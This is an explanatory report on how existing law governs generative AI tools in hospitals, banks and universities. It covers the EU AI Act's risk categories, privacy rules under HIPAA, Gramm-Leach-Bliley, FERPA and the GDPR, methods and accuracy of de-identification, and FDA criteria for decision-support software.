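# Rules for Generative AI in Healthcare, Finance and Higher Education, and How Organisations and Researchers Work Within Them

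## Why the same AI tool meets different rules in a hospital, a bank and a university

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or computer code in response to a request, called a prompt. Most people know it as a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. These chatbots run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict which words should come next, and then trained further to follow instructions. One model can draft a letter, write code or condense a long report without anyone building a separate program for each job. This flexibility makes it useful to hospitals, banks and universities, but also awkward to regulate. Regulators could judge most older software against its single purpose, but a language model has no fixed purpose, its answers vary from one run to the next, and some of them are fluent but false. It also usually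 runs on a supplier's computers, so whatever a user types leaves the institution.

A tool that only summarises documents does the same work in a hospital, a bank and a university, but its mistakes cause different harm. A doctor gives it the transcript of a consultation and receives a draft note for the patient's record. If the note omits a penicillin allergy, the next prescription may injure the patient. A loan officer gives it an application, some accounts and an employer's letter, and receives a page for the colleague who will decide on the loan. If the page omits a second income, the applicant may lose the loan and never learn why. A lecturer gives it a student's essay and receives a paragraph on the argument. If the paragraph misstates the argument, the student gets the wrong mark but can probably appeal.

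Legislators wrote most of the rules for these situations long before generative AI existed. The rules depend on the kind of record, decision, product or institution involved, and rarely on the technology. The same summariser therefore falls under different rules in a hospital, a bank and a university, and many of those rules don't mention AI.

### The layers of rules

Legislatures pass statutes, and the consequences of breaking one vary. They can include fines, lawsuits and, for some offences, prosecution. A US patient cannot sue a hospital under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, but the government can fine the hospital. A borrower who suffers discrimination can sue the lender under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A university that breaks FERPA, the federal law on student records, risks losing its federal funding, but students cannot sue under it.

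Binding regulations rank below statutes. A government agency writes them under powers granted by a statute, usually after publishing a draft and taking comments, and that statute normally sets the penalties. A court can strike down a regulation if the agency has exceeded its powers. In the European Union, however, a "regulation" is itself a law, adopted by the European Parliament and the Council of member states, that applies directly in every member country.

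Guidance is a regulator's published view of how to comply with the law, and it is usually not binding by itself. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises US national banks, issued a framework for its examiners on banks' use of AI. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework sets no enforceable standards, and its advice is phrased as what a bank "may" do, such as document what a system is for and assess each use before deployment. A bank that ignores the framework breaks no rule, but ignoring it would be unwise because the examiners who use it also judge whether the bank is well run.

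Guidance can also loosen a rule. A regulator may announce that it will not enforce a requirement against certain products. This is called enforcement discretion, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses it for some health software. The requirement remains law, and the regulator can reverse its decision far more quickly than it could rewrite a regulation.

Professional duty matters most in medicine. Doctors and nurses hold licences that a licensing board can suspend or revoke, and courts judge a doctor's conduct by what a competent colleague would have done. A doctor who signs a summary that omits a patient's allergy is responsible for the error, whether a person or an AI tool drafted it. Most loan officers answer for a comparable mistake mainly to their employer, as do lecturers, whose obligations to students come from employment contracts and academic custom.

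A hospital, bank or university sets its own policy within the law and enforces it through retraining, discipline or dismissal for staff, and penalties ranging from a lost mark to expulsion for students. Policies can differ sharply between institutions that face similar law. For *Generative AI and LLMs in Industry*, Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) collected documents from 160 companies in fourteen sectors. Among the banks, JPMorgan Chase restricted staff use of ChatGPT, while Mizuho, a Japanese bank, gave 45,000 employees permission to use generative AI. The collection is a better guide to the range of attitudes than to the rules staff work under, because the researchers accepted press interviews with company heads where they found no published policy.

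Finally, the supplier's contract binds only the parties to it. The supplier writes the standard terms, but a large customer may negotiate better ones. A customer that breaks the terms can lose the service or owe damages, and a supplier that breaks them may also owe damages. Regulators also use contracts to extend their reach. For example, HIPAA requires a hospital to sign a particular kind of agreement before an outside company handles patients' information on its behalf.

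The restrictions from each layer add up. A university policy or a supplier's terms can forbid something the law allows, but neither can permit something the law forbids. The rule that limits what a loan officer or lecturer can do is therefore often the most local one, and it may not apply to a colleague at another institution.

### Product regulators, resident examiners and self-government

In medicine, the FDA regulates products. It decides whether the riskier medical devices may be sold in the United States, and its powers over devices apply mainly to manufacturers. Congress has barred it from interfering with a doctor's choice to use a lawfully marketed device on a patient. The FDA can regulate the clinic's summariser only if the software counts as a medical device. If it doesn't, the hospital can use it without federal review of the product, and the hospital and the doctor who signs the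 note are left to find its faults.

Bank supervisors inspect banks regularly rather than approving a summariser before a bank adopts it. Examiners from the OCC, the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation inspect each US bank, generally every twelve to eighteen months, and keep permanent teams at the largest. The European Central Bank and the Bank of England supervise large banks in a similar way. Examiners can ask how the bank tested a tool, who is responsible for it and what happens when it fails, and it makes little difference whether the bank bought or built the tool. Supervisors can therefore see AI in daily use, which the FDA rarely can. Examination findings are confidential, so it is hard to tell from public evidence how well this supervision works.

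No outside body does either job for the lecturer's summariser. Universities set their own courses, examinations and disciplinary codes, and outside bodies check the institution and its procedures. In the United States those bodies are accreditors, private associations that review each university in cycles of up to ten years. A university that loses accreditation also loses its students' access to federal financial aid, which is far too severe a penalty for choosing a bad marking tool. England has a statutory regulator, the Office for Students, which registers universities and can fine them. Many European countries have national quality agencies. Research funders attach conditions to their grants and can withhold money. An outside body will probably hear of the summariser only if a student complains, and even then it will usually look at whether the university followed its own procedure.

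One person can be subject to several of these regimes at once. A doctor at a university hospital who uses the summariser to study patients' notes must follow the hospital's confidentiality rules, the university's research rules and the funder's conditions.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union also has a general law, the AI Act, that applies alongside these separate systems. In force since August 2024, it applies to "providers", who develop an AI system or put it on the market under their own name, and to "deployers", who use one in their work. As the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out, it covers providers that sell into the Union wherever they are based, including American software companies.

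The Act sorts uses by risk. It bans a few practices, including inferring the emotions of students or employees, except for medical or safety reasons. It permits high-risk uses subject to detailed requirements. It requires disclosure for some other systems, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, and places almost no requirements on most remaining uses. Companies that develop general-purpose models, the kind the summariser runs on, have separate obligations.

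An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. Its use may be on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* page gives in full. Under Article 6(1), it is also high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to certify the product. Medical devices can qualify in this second way, but many of the simplest need no outside certificate and so fall outside the high-risk category.

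| Use | Route into the high-risk category | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a person's creditworthiness or setting a credit score | Annex III, point 5(b) | 2 December 2027 |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life or health insurance | Annex III, point 5(c) | 2 December 2027 |
| Deciding admission to a university | Annex III, point 3(a) | 2 December 2027 |
| Evaluating learning outcomes, which includes marking | Annex III, point 3(b) | 2 December 2027 |
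| Watching for cheating during tests | Annex III, point 3(d) | 2 December 2027 |
| Triage of emergency patients | Annex III, point 5(d) | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need outside certification | Article 6(1) and Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Annex III requirements, which were due in August 2026, and those for products, which were due a year later. Legislators cited delays to the technical standards that companies need to show compliance and to the national authorities meant to enforce the law. The original bans have applied since February 2025, and providers whose systems were generating synthetic text, images or audio on the EU market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to mark that output as artificial. Employers must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI,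 but they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge, according to the text of the amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider will have to manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. A deployer will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep logs. Public bodies, and lenders that use AI to score credit, will also have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use. Most breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower ceilings for smaller firms. Each member state decides how far public bodies can be fined, which matters in countries where most hospitals and universities are public.

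In the running example, the rules depend heavily on each tool's intended purpose. The clinic's summariser is outside Annex III so long as nobody uses it for triage, and it is high-risk only if it is a medical device that needs a certificate. The bank's summariser is closer to being high-risk. A system that scores applicants is plainly high-risk, but the Act exempts an Annex III system that only does preparatory work for a human assessment and poses no significant risk. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, which includes automated analysis of a person's economic situation. A summary that only condenses the file might therefore be exempt, but one that also assesses the applicant's reliability probably would not be. A supplier that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale, and the authorities can ask to see it.

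Marking raises the same difficulty. A summary that helps a lecturer find her way around an essay may be preparatory, whereas a suggested grade evaluates learning. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include clearly high-risk examples, such as an automated system that reviews applications, transcripts and test scores to determine who is eligible for admission. Software that monitors students for cheating in a test is also high-risk, although software that detects financial fraud is exempt from the credit-scoring entry.

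A university can also take on a provider's duties by accident. If its lecturers start using a general chatbot to award grades, a use its supplier never intended, the university may become the provider because it has changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one. It would then be responsible for the required documentation and testing. The original supplier must normally help a new provider with technical information, but under the 2026 amendments this duty does not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This could leave the university without the technical information it needs to meet its obligations.

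A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the requirements until its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. This exemption may be short for generative AI because suppliers often replace their models, but whether replacing the model in an existing product counts as a significant change is likely to be disputed.

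Even this general law relies on existing sector regulators. Financial supervisors will normally enforce it in banks, and device authorities will enforce it for medical devices. The Commission has until August 2027 to lift particular requirements where product-safety laws, including those on medical devices, already give equivalent protection. Education has no obvious regulator for this role, so each member state has to choose or create an authority to oversee marking and admissions software.

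### American law and the word "super intelligence"

Neither the United Kingdom nor the United States has a general AI statute of this kind, and both regulate AI mainly through sector rules. Several US states, including Texas and Utah, have passed AI laws that apply across sectors. The presidential order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) commits the federal government to challenging such laws in court but cannot repeal them, so they stand unless a court, Congress or the state itself removes them.

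In the United States, President Trump has also directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write "artificial intelligence". He signed the directive, Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), on 29 September 2026. The order defines SI as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, although elsewhere "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the definition, which extends to any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" towards objectives set by people, and so includes even a modest credit-scoring model.

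The change affects letters, websites, reports and policy documents. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), existing rules, contracts and grants keep their wording, and the order gave the president's science adviser sixty days to draft a definition for Congress and advise on whether it should replace the one in the statute. For now, both terms are in use. The FDA (2026) warns visitors to its website that they may see both, and its SI page still links to a "Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary". The OCC's framework for bank examiners has SI in its title and covers the same technologies as before. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", so a hospital in Los Angeles can receive a federal notice about SI and a state notice about AI that concern the same summariser.

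## What patient, customer and student information may be given to an AI tool

When a doctor uses an AI tool to summarise a transcript, the whole transcript goes to the supplier's servers for the model to process, including lines such as "Ruth Hall, born 4 March 1961, allergic to penicillin". The supplier usually stores a copy for some days or months, and its staff may be able to open it when they investigate a fault or suspected misuse. Depending on the contract, the supplier may also train later models on the text or pass it to other companies, such as the cloud firm whose machines it rents. The supplier should eventually delete its copy.

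In the United States, the law that applies to these steps depends mainly on who sent the line. HIPAA binds most hospitals, clinics and health insurers, which it calls covered entities, and the contractors that handle patient information for them. It does not bind Ruth Hall, who may paste her own record into any chatbot, and it generally does not protect the copy she creates there. The same applies to people who use ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in 2026 and which The HIPAA Journal describes as a consumer service.

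### Patient records

HIPAA covers protected health information (PHI), which is information that a covered entity creates or receives, that identifies a person, and that relates to their health, care or payment for care. Holland & Hart's *AI Chatbots and HIPAA* applies this definition both to what staff enter into a generative AI tool and to what the tool generates, so a draft note that the tool writes from a transcript is as confidential as the transcript.

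HIPAA's Privacy Rule forbids a hospital to use or disclose PHI unless the rule permits it or the patient authorises it in writing. The broadest permission covers treatment, payment and "health care operations", which include quality reviews and staff training. Drafting Ruth Hall's note is treatment, preparing her bill is payment, and checking a hundred notes for missed allergies is operations. The hospital can use a summariser for all of these without asking her, but it would need her authorisation to sell her information or use it for most marketing. Research has separate permissions. State law can be stricter. New Mexico, for example, requires patient consent for disclosures of electronic records, according to CCSB's *HIPAA Update* (2026).

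Even for a permitted purpose, the hospital must usually limit PHI to the minimum necessary. The main exemption covers disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, and a software supplier is not a provider. A tool that drafts today's note should therefore receive today's transcript and perhaps the medication list, but not thirty years of records by default. Language models often give better answers when they have more context, and the rule contains no formula for balancing better answers against the limit on data. The rule is 25 years old, and in the Network for Public Health Law's *The HIPAA Minimum Necessary Rule in the Age of Data Modernization* (2025), lawyers had to work out afresh how it applies to modern public health reporting.

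The supplier of a hosted summariser is normally a "business associate", a company that creates, receives, maintains or transmits PHI on a covered entity's behalf. ITECS's *HIPAA and AI in 2026* (2026) cites federal guidance that a cloud provider storing PHI is generally a business associate even when the data is encrypted and the provider cannot read it. The hospital must sign a business associate agreement before giving the supplier PHI. The agreement must define how the supplier may use the information and require it to protect the data, report breaches, hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions, and return or destroy the data when the contract ends, if feasible.

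Training is the hardest use to fit into such an agreement. With narrow exceptions, such as the supplier's own administration, the agreement cannot let the supplier do anything with PHI that the hospital could not do itself. Improving a commercial model for other customers is difficult to describe as Ruth Hall's treatment or her hospital's operations. The agreement may, however, permit the supplier to de-identify the data, after which HIPAA no longer applies and the supplier can train on what remains. A hospital that objects has to find that clause and strike it out before training begins, because nobody can readily return or destroy information that has already altered a model's parameters.

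Even with an agreement in place, the Security Rule, HIPAA's regulation on electronic PHI, requires both hospital and supplier to analyse and reduce the risks to the data. The Office for Civil Rights (OCR), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), enforces HIPAA. Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026) reports that OCR's director, Paula Stannard, told the meeting that organisations should apply the Security Rule to AI as they would to any other technology. In January 2025 HHS proposed amendments that would explicitly cover PHI in AI training data and require written inventories of AI software, according to CCSB. HHS now expects to issue the final version in July 2027, according to Thompson Coburn's *Update on Amendments to HIPAA Privacy and Security Rules*.

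OCR also acts directly against suppliers. On 5 March 2026 it announced a settlement with MMG Fusion, a software company that receives PHI from covered entities and communicates with their patients. Physicians Practice's *HHS OCR's continued enforcement under its Risk Analysis Initiative* (2026) reports that this was the twelfth settlement in a campaign against organisations that fail to analyse their security risks. The article does not link MMG Fusion's failures to AI, but a company that hosts a hospital's summariser holds the same kind of data under the same rule.

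HHS changed the Privacy Rule in November 2026, and the final rule takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice from GAO, Congress's audit office. Organisations have until July 2027 to comply, with more time to amend qualifying business associate agreements (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). The change most relevant to AI lets them send PHI, without the patient's authorisation, to social services agencies and community organisations that help coordinate an individual's care. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*, gives the example of an insurer's care manager who needs to talk to a housing agency about a diabetic patient. Many such agencies are not covered entities, and if a caseworker at one of these pastes the referral into a chatbot, HIPAA will usually not apply.

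HHS also considered loosening the minimum necessary rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), written before the rule changes were published, listed a possible exception for care coordination involving health plans. Hospitals and insurers should check the published text before relying on that exception to widen an AI tool's access to patient information.

### Customer records

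The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 protects "nonpublic personal information", which includes most of what a bank learns about someone who wants a financial product for personal, family or household purposes. The Act covers a loan officer's file on such a person's car loan, but generally not a company's application for credit.

The Act's privacy rule is much more permissive than HIPAA. A bank may share customers' information with an unrelated company for many purposes if it has told them and given them a chance to opt out. It does not have to offer the opt-out when it uses a service provider, as long as the contract prevents the provider from using the information for anything else. The loan officer's summariser fits this exception. A supplier that trained its general model on the loan files probably would not, and the bank would then have to offer the opt-out before sharing them. The bank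 could still share the files of customers who ignored the notice, whereas a hospital that needs a patient's authorisation cannot treat silence as consent.

The Act has no equivalent of the minimum necessary rule, but it does require security. Banking regulators' guidelines require each bank to run a written security programme, choose service providers with care and bind them by contract to protect customer data. Non-bank lenders follow the Federal Trade Commission's more specific Safeguards Rule. Among other things, it requires them to dispose of customer information within two years of last using it to serve the customer, unless they have a legitimate need to keep it. These lenders should therefore find out how long their AI suppliers keep prompts, because a lender can miss the deadline if customer information remains in a supplier's logs.

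The main recent change in finance is the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) 2024 amendment of Regulation S-P, which applies these duties to brokers, investment advisers, funds and similar firms. Larger firms, including advisers that manage at least $1.5 billion, had to comply by 3 December 2025, and smaller ones by 3 June 2026 (Mondaq, *December 3, 2025 Deadline Approaching for Large Registered Investment Advisers*). The new duties include an incident response programme, oversight of service providers and notice to customers of certain breaches within 30 days (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Reminder*, 2026). Firms must also have procedures designed to ensure that service providers tell them of a security incident within 72 hours (JD Supra, *Amended Regulation S-P*).

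Regulation S-P's definition of a service provider may not cover every company that handles customer information. Jenner & Block's *The SEC Expands Its Cybersecurity Oversight by Adopting Regulation S-P Amendments* quotes the definition as covering third parties with access to customer information through services provided "directly" to the firm. If an adviser buys a note-taking application whose maker sends the text to a separate model company, the application's maker is clearly a service provider, but the model company may not be. The adviser then has to ensure, through its contract with the application's maker, that it learns of a breach at the model company in time.

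### Student records

FERPA protects education records, meaning those that directly relate to a student and that a university, or someone acting for it, maintains. These include marks and, usually, essays that a lecturer has collected. The university needs the student's written consent before it discloses identifiable information from these records, unless a statutory exception applies. FERPA does not apply when students put their own essays into a chatbot, because the university has disclosed nothing.

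Universities that give student data to an AI supplier usually rely on the "school official" exception. The Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) and Its Exceptions* explains that a contractor or consultant can qualify as a school official if it does work for which the university would otherwise use employees, and if the university directly controls how it uses and keeps the records. The supplier must also have a legitimate educational interest, as the university defines it in its annual notice to students, and may not pass the data on or reuse it for other purposes.

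Direct control is the hardest condition for AI products to meet. If a lecturer pastes an essay into a personal chatbot account, the university has no influence over the terms the lecturer accepted, so the exception almost certainly does not apply. It may not cover an approved product either. VKTR, an online publication about AI in the workplace, argues that the exception often cannot justify suppliers controlling how student data is retained or using it to improve their models. FERPA does not require a written contract for this exception, but a university without one would struggle to show that it had direct control.

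The FERPA regulations were last significantly amended in 2011 and contain no clear cybersecurity requirements (Clarke, 2026). Recent federal activity has not added any. The Department of Education's August 2026 guidance on classroom technology is advisory, according to *USED Releases Guidance on Ed Tech in Schools* (Ellerson Ng, 2026). *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (Cole and Donley, 2026) reports that the department's investigations since March 2025 have included several into policies that stop schools from telling parents about a student's gender identity. Financial aid offices face firmer security rules than the rest of a university, because the Safeguards Rule applies to them much as it does to a lender.

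### The same information under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to hospitals, banks and universities, and it still applies when one organisation passes data to another. The organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the "controller", and a company that handles the data on its instructions is a "processor". The controller needs a legal basis, not necessarily consent, for each use. Using health data requires a further justification, such as providing care under a duty of professional secrecy. The GDPR's version of the minimum necessary rule, called data minimisation, has no exemption for treatment.

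A supplier that trains its own models on a customer's data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. Extra conditions also apply to sending data outside the European Economic Area. Many American suppliers meet them by certifying under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which the EU's General Court upheld in September 2025. The United Kingdom has a similar law, which Parliament amended through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

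| Step | HIPAA | Gramm-Leach-Bliley and Regulation S-P | FERPA (school official exception) | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Risk analysis and safeguards | Written security programme | Direct control, but no detailed security standard | Security suited to the risk |
| Access by supplier's staff | Only as the agreement allows | Only to provide the service | Only for the university's purpose | Only on the controller's instructions |
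| Training the supplier's own models | Rarely, unless it de-identifies the data first | Usually after notice and a chance to opt out | Not on identifiable data | Supplier needs its own legal basis |
| Onward transfer | Subcontractors accept the same restrictions | Limits on reuse and redisclosure | Only for the original purpose | Controller approves; extra conditions abroad |
| Deletion | At contract end, if feasible | Secure disposal; two-year limit for many non-bank lenders | No fixed deadline | At contract end, or once no longer needed |
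| Telling people about a breach | Within 60 days | Within 30 days under Regulation S-P | No specific duty | Without undue delay if the risk to them is high |

### Removing the identifiers

A hospital with a suitable agreement can send Ruth Hall's full name to the summariser. De-identification matters when the hospital wants to do more than this, such as give notes to a company that will not sign an agreement. Information de-identified by either of HIPAA's two methods is no longer PHI.

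Safe Harbor is a checklist. The hospital must remove eighteen kinds of identifier relating to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household:

- names
- places smaller than a state, although the first three digits of a postcode may stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover
- dates more exact than a year, and ages over 89
- telephone numbers
- fax numbers
- email addresses
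- Social Security numbers
- medical record numbers
- health plan numbers
- account numbers
- certificate and licence numbers
- vehicle identifiers, including number plates
- device identifiers and serial numbers
- web addresses
- internet protocol (IP) addresses
- biometric identifiers such as fingerprints
- full-face photographs
- any other unique number, characteristic or code

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify the patient. Ruth Hall's line becomes "born 1961, allergic to penicillin".

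Expert determination relies on the judgement of someone with suitable statistical knowledge instead of a checklist. The expert must conclude that the risk of the recipient identifying a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, is "very small", and must document the methods and results. The regulation gives no number for "very small". An expert may allow exact dates to stay, which matters to anyone studying the course of an illness, or may require the removal of a rare diagnosis that Safe Harbor would leave in.

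Identifiers are hard to remove from clinical notes because they sit in ordinary sentences, but language models have done this better than older software. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) compares tools on notes from children's cancer care. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 found 96.0 per cent of the identifiers (its recall), and 88.3 per cent of the passages it flagged were identifiers (its precision). Tools without a language model found between 57.4 and 80.1 per cent of the identifiers. DeepSeek V3.2 found 98.3 per cent, but it wrongly flagged 2,264 passages, compared with Sonnet's 679. As the title indicates, the reference answers also missed some identifiers, so a high score against them can overstate a tool's accuracy.

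Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, ran a language model on local hardware so that no notes went to a supplier. He combined it with conventional detectors and tested several versions on nursing notes containing 889 identifying passages. The version tuned to miss as little as possible found 98.9 per cent of the passages, missing about ten. Its precision was about 54 per cent, so nearly half of what it flagged was harmless text. A more selective version reached 83.2 per cent precision but found only 96.5 per cent of the passages. Removing too much can delete clinical information, for example when a tool mistakes a drug for a surname. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) surveys the field with this loss in view.

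A high average can also hide a weak category. On the 1,381 varied notes in *SHIELD* (2026), the best models averaged 90 per cent recall across nine categories, but none found more than 66 per cent of locations. Newer models may do better, but a hospital would need to test them on its own notes to know.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 notes with five identifiers in each. A tool with 99 per cent recall would miss 500 of the 50,000 identifiers. If the misses fall at random, about 490 notes would still contain at least one identifier. At the 96 per cent recall that Sonnet achieved, 2,000 identifiers would remain, spread over roughly 1,850 notes.

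Safe Harbor makes no allowance for error, so any note that still contains a listed identifier is not de-identified. The hospital does not know which notes these are, so it cannot safely release the set as it stands. Some misses may not matter legally, since *SHIELD* counts doctors' names, which Safe Harbor does not require a hospital to remove. Adding a second tool would help less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest, because two tools tend to miss the same odd spellings and unfamiliar place names. Reading every note at two minutes each would take about 333 hours, and human readers also miss identifiers.

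Under expert determination, the 500 missed identifiers do not automatically disqualify the notes. The expert would consider what the identifiers are, since an admission date reveals much less than a full name, as well as who will receive the notes and under what restrictions. The hospital can also replace the identifiers it finds with realistic substitutes instead of blanks. A reader who sees "Ruth Hall" then cannot easily tell whether the name is one of the 500 real identifiers or one of the 49,500 substitutes, although a determined attacker may be able to detect patterns in the substitutes. An expert could reasonably approve these notes for a recipient bound by contract but not for publication online.

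FERPA's test is whether the university has reasonably determined that nobody could identify the student, taking account of other available information. Clarke treats de-identification as a loophole that suppliers can use. The GDPR is stricter in one respect, because notes remain personal data for a hospital that replaces names with codes but keeps the key. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in *EDPS v SRB*, that coded data might not be personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. Two months later, the European Commission proposed writing a similar approach into the GDPR.

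### Consumer accounts, enterprise accounts and local models

The same model can be lawful or unlawful to use with the same document, depending on the account. Consumer terms commonly allow the supplier to train on conversations unless the user opts out, and to let staff review some of them. Since 2025 Anthropic has asked consumer users whether it may train on their chats. It announced that it would keep chats for up to five years if users agree and for about 30 days if they decline. Opting out does not make a consumer account suitable for Ruth Hall's record, because the hospital still has no business associate agreement. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) prohibits customers without such an agreement from using its services with PHI. Staff who use personal accounts anyway, a practice known as shadow AI, can expose their employer to a reportable breach by pasting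 in a single record.

Enterprise contracts typically exclude training on customers' data by default, let an administrator set retention periods and include the data-processing terms that the GDPR requires. However, a plan's name doesn't reliably indicate its terms. *Is ChatGPT HIPAA Compliant?* (2026), by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, reports that OpenAI would not sign a business associate agreement for its Team plan or for the Business plan that customers buy online. A supplier that promises not to train on prompts may still store them to look for abuse, and its staff may still read the ones its systems flag. Some suppliers offer approved customers "zero data retention", under which they do not keep prompts after the model has answered, apart from limited exceptions in the contract.

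If an institution runs a model on its own machines, no data goes to the supplier, so a hospital needs no business associate agreement for it and a European university does not have to justify a transfer abroad. The institution has to secure the server itself, limit which staff can read the logs and delete the logs on time. It also usually has to accept a weaker model than the best hosted ones. A hospital that runs an open model on rented cloud servers still needs a business associate agreement with the cloud company.

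Courts can override any of these deletion terms. In May 2025 a federal judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had erased. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the university version ChatGPT Edu, or business customers with zero data retention. The duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. Until then, a lecturer who had pasted an essay into a personal account and deleted the chat could not have made OpenAI erase it.

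## When health software becomes a medical device

A hospital can follow every confidentiality rule and still buy a summariser that leaves out Ruth Hall's penicillin allergy, because those rules have little to do with whether software handles her information correctly. In the United States, the FDA checks whether health software is safe and effective, but only if it is a medical device.

A device's manufacturer must register with the FDA, run a quality system and report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused. Many low-risk devices can be sold without review. Most moderate-risk devices need clearance before sale, normally through the "510(k)" route, which requires the company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already lawfully on the market. A new kind of product with no equivalent on the market can use a route called De Novo. The riskiest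 devices need full approval, usually with clinical trials.

According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), AI is legally a medical device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease, and the FDA does not typically regulate AI for administrative work such as scheduling or billing. The agency judges intent mainly from the maker's claims in labelling and advertising. A general chatbot whose maker does not promote it for medical use is therefore usually not a device, even if a doctor regularly asks it about rashes. If another company builds a product for diagnosing rashes on the same model, that product may well be a device.

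Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device in 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act, which excluded software for running a health facility, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping patient records, and storing or displaying data. The Act also excluded some clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care. Most disputes over whether language models are medical devices concern this last exclusion.

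### The four criteria

Decision support software falls outside the definition of a medical device only if it meets all four criteria in the statute. The FDA published a final interpretation of the criteria in 2022 and a looser one, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in January 2026. That March, two FDA officials explained the new version with worked examples in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026).

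Under the first criterion, the software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern from equipment that measures the body. The FDA reads "pattern" as repeated measurements. Blood pressure readings from separate clinic visits are generally not a pattern, but hourly pulse and oxygen readings are, as are glucose readings sent by a wearable sensor every 30 minutes. Software may use a radiologist's written account of a scan, but it may not measure the scan itself.

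The second criterion limits decision support to displaying, analysing or printing medical information, which can be about the patient or general, such as clinical guidelines and published studies. The FDA takes this to mean information that clinicians would generally discuss with each other or with a patient, and whose relevance rests on well-understood and accepted sources. This includes symptoms and discharge summaries, but not a genetic variant with no established bearing on the recommendation.

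Language models have trouble here because they are trained on huge amounts of text of uneven quality, and it is usually impossible to trace an answer to its source. The FDA's examples of devices include software that recommends a diagnosis using information that can't be verified as coming from accepted sources. A supplier can reduce the problem by making the model answer from a fixed library of guidelines and cite the passages it used.

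The third criterion requires the software to support a health care professional in preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition, or to make recommendations to them about it. Software for patients therefore does not meet this criterion. The FDA also holds that software which gives the professional one specific diagnosis or treatment directs their judgement rather than supporting it. Software that offers a list of options meets the criterion, even if it ranks them.

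Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that suppliers state who should use the product and for what, list the information it needs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated it. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient and what remains unknown. The FDA also considers urgency, because time pressure increases automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when they should question it. An alarm for sepsis or stroke therefore does not meet this requirement.

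Asking a language model for its reasons does not fully meet this last test, because those reasons are also generated text and may not match the computation behind the recommendation. Links to the guideline passage and the relevant line in the patient's record give the doctor sources she can check without trusting the model.

### One recommendation instead of a list

In its 2022 guidance the FDA treated software that offered a single specific answer as a device. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) recounts critics' objection that this forced developers "to engineer artificial choice" even where guidelines pointed to one best course. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach, and it no longer intends to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The National Law Review's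 *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) connects the change to the Trump administration's emphasis on deregulation.

The FDA did this through enforcement discretion and did not change its reading of the statute, so a tool that gives a single answer is still legally a device. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls the result "a bit confusing" because a specific output still formally fails the criterion.

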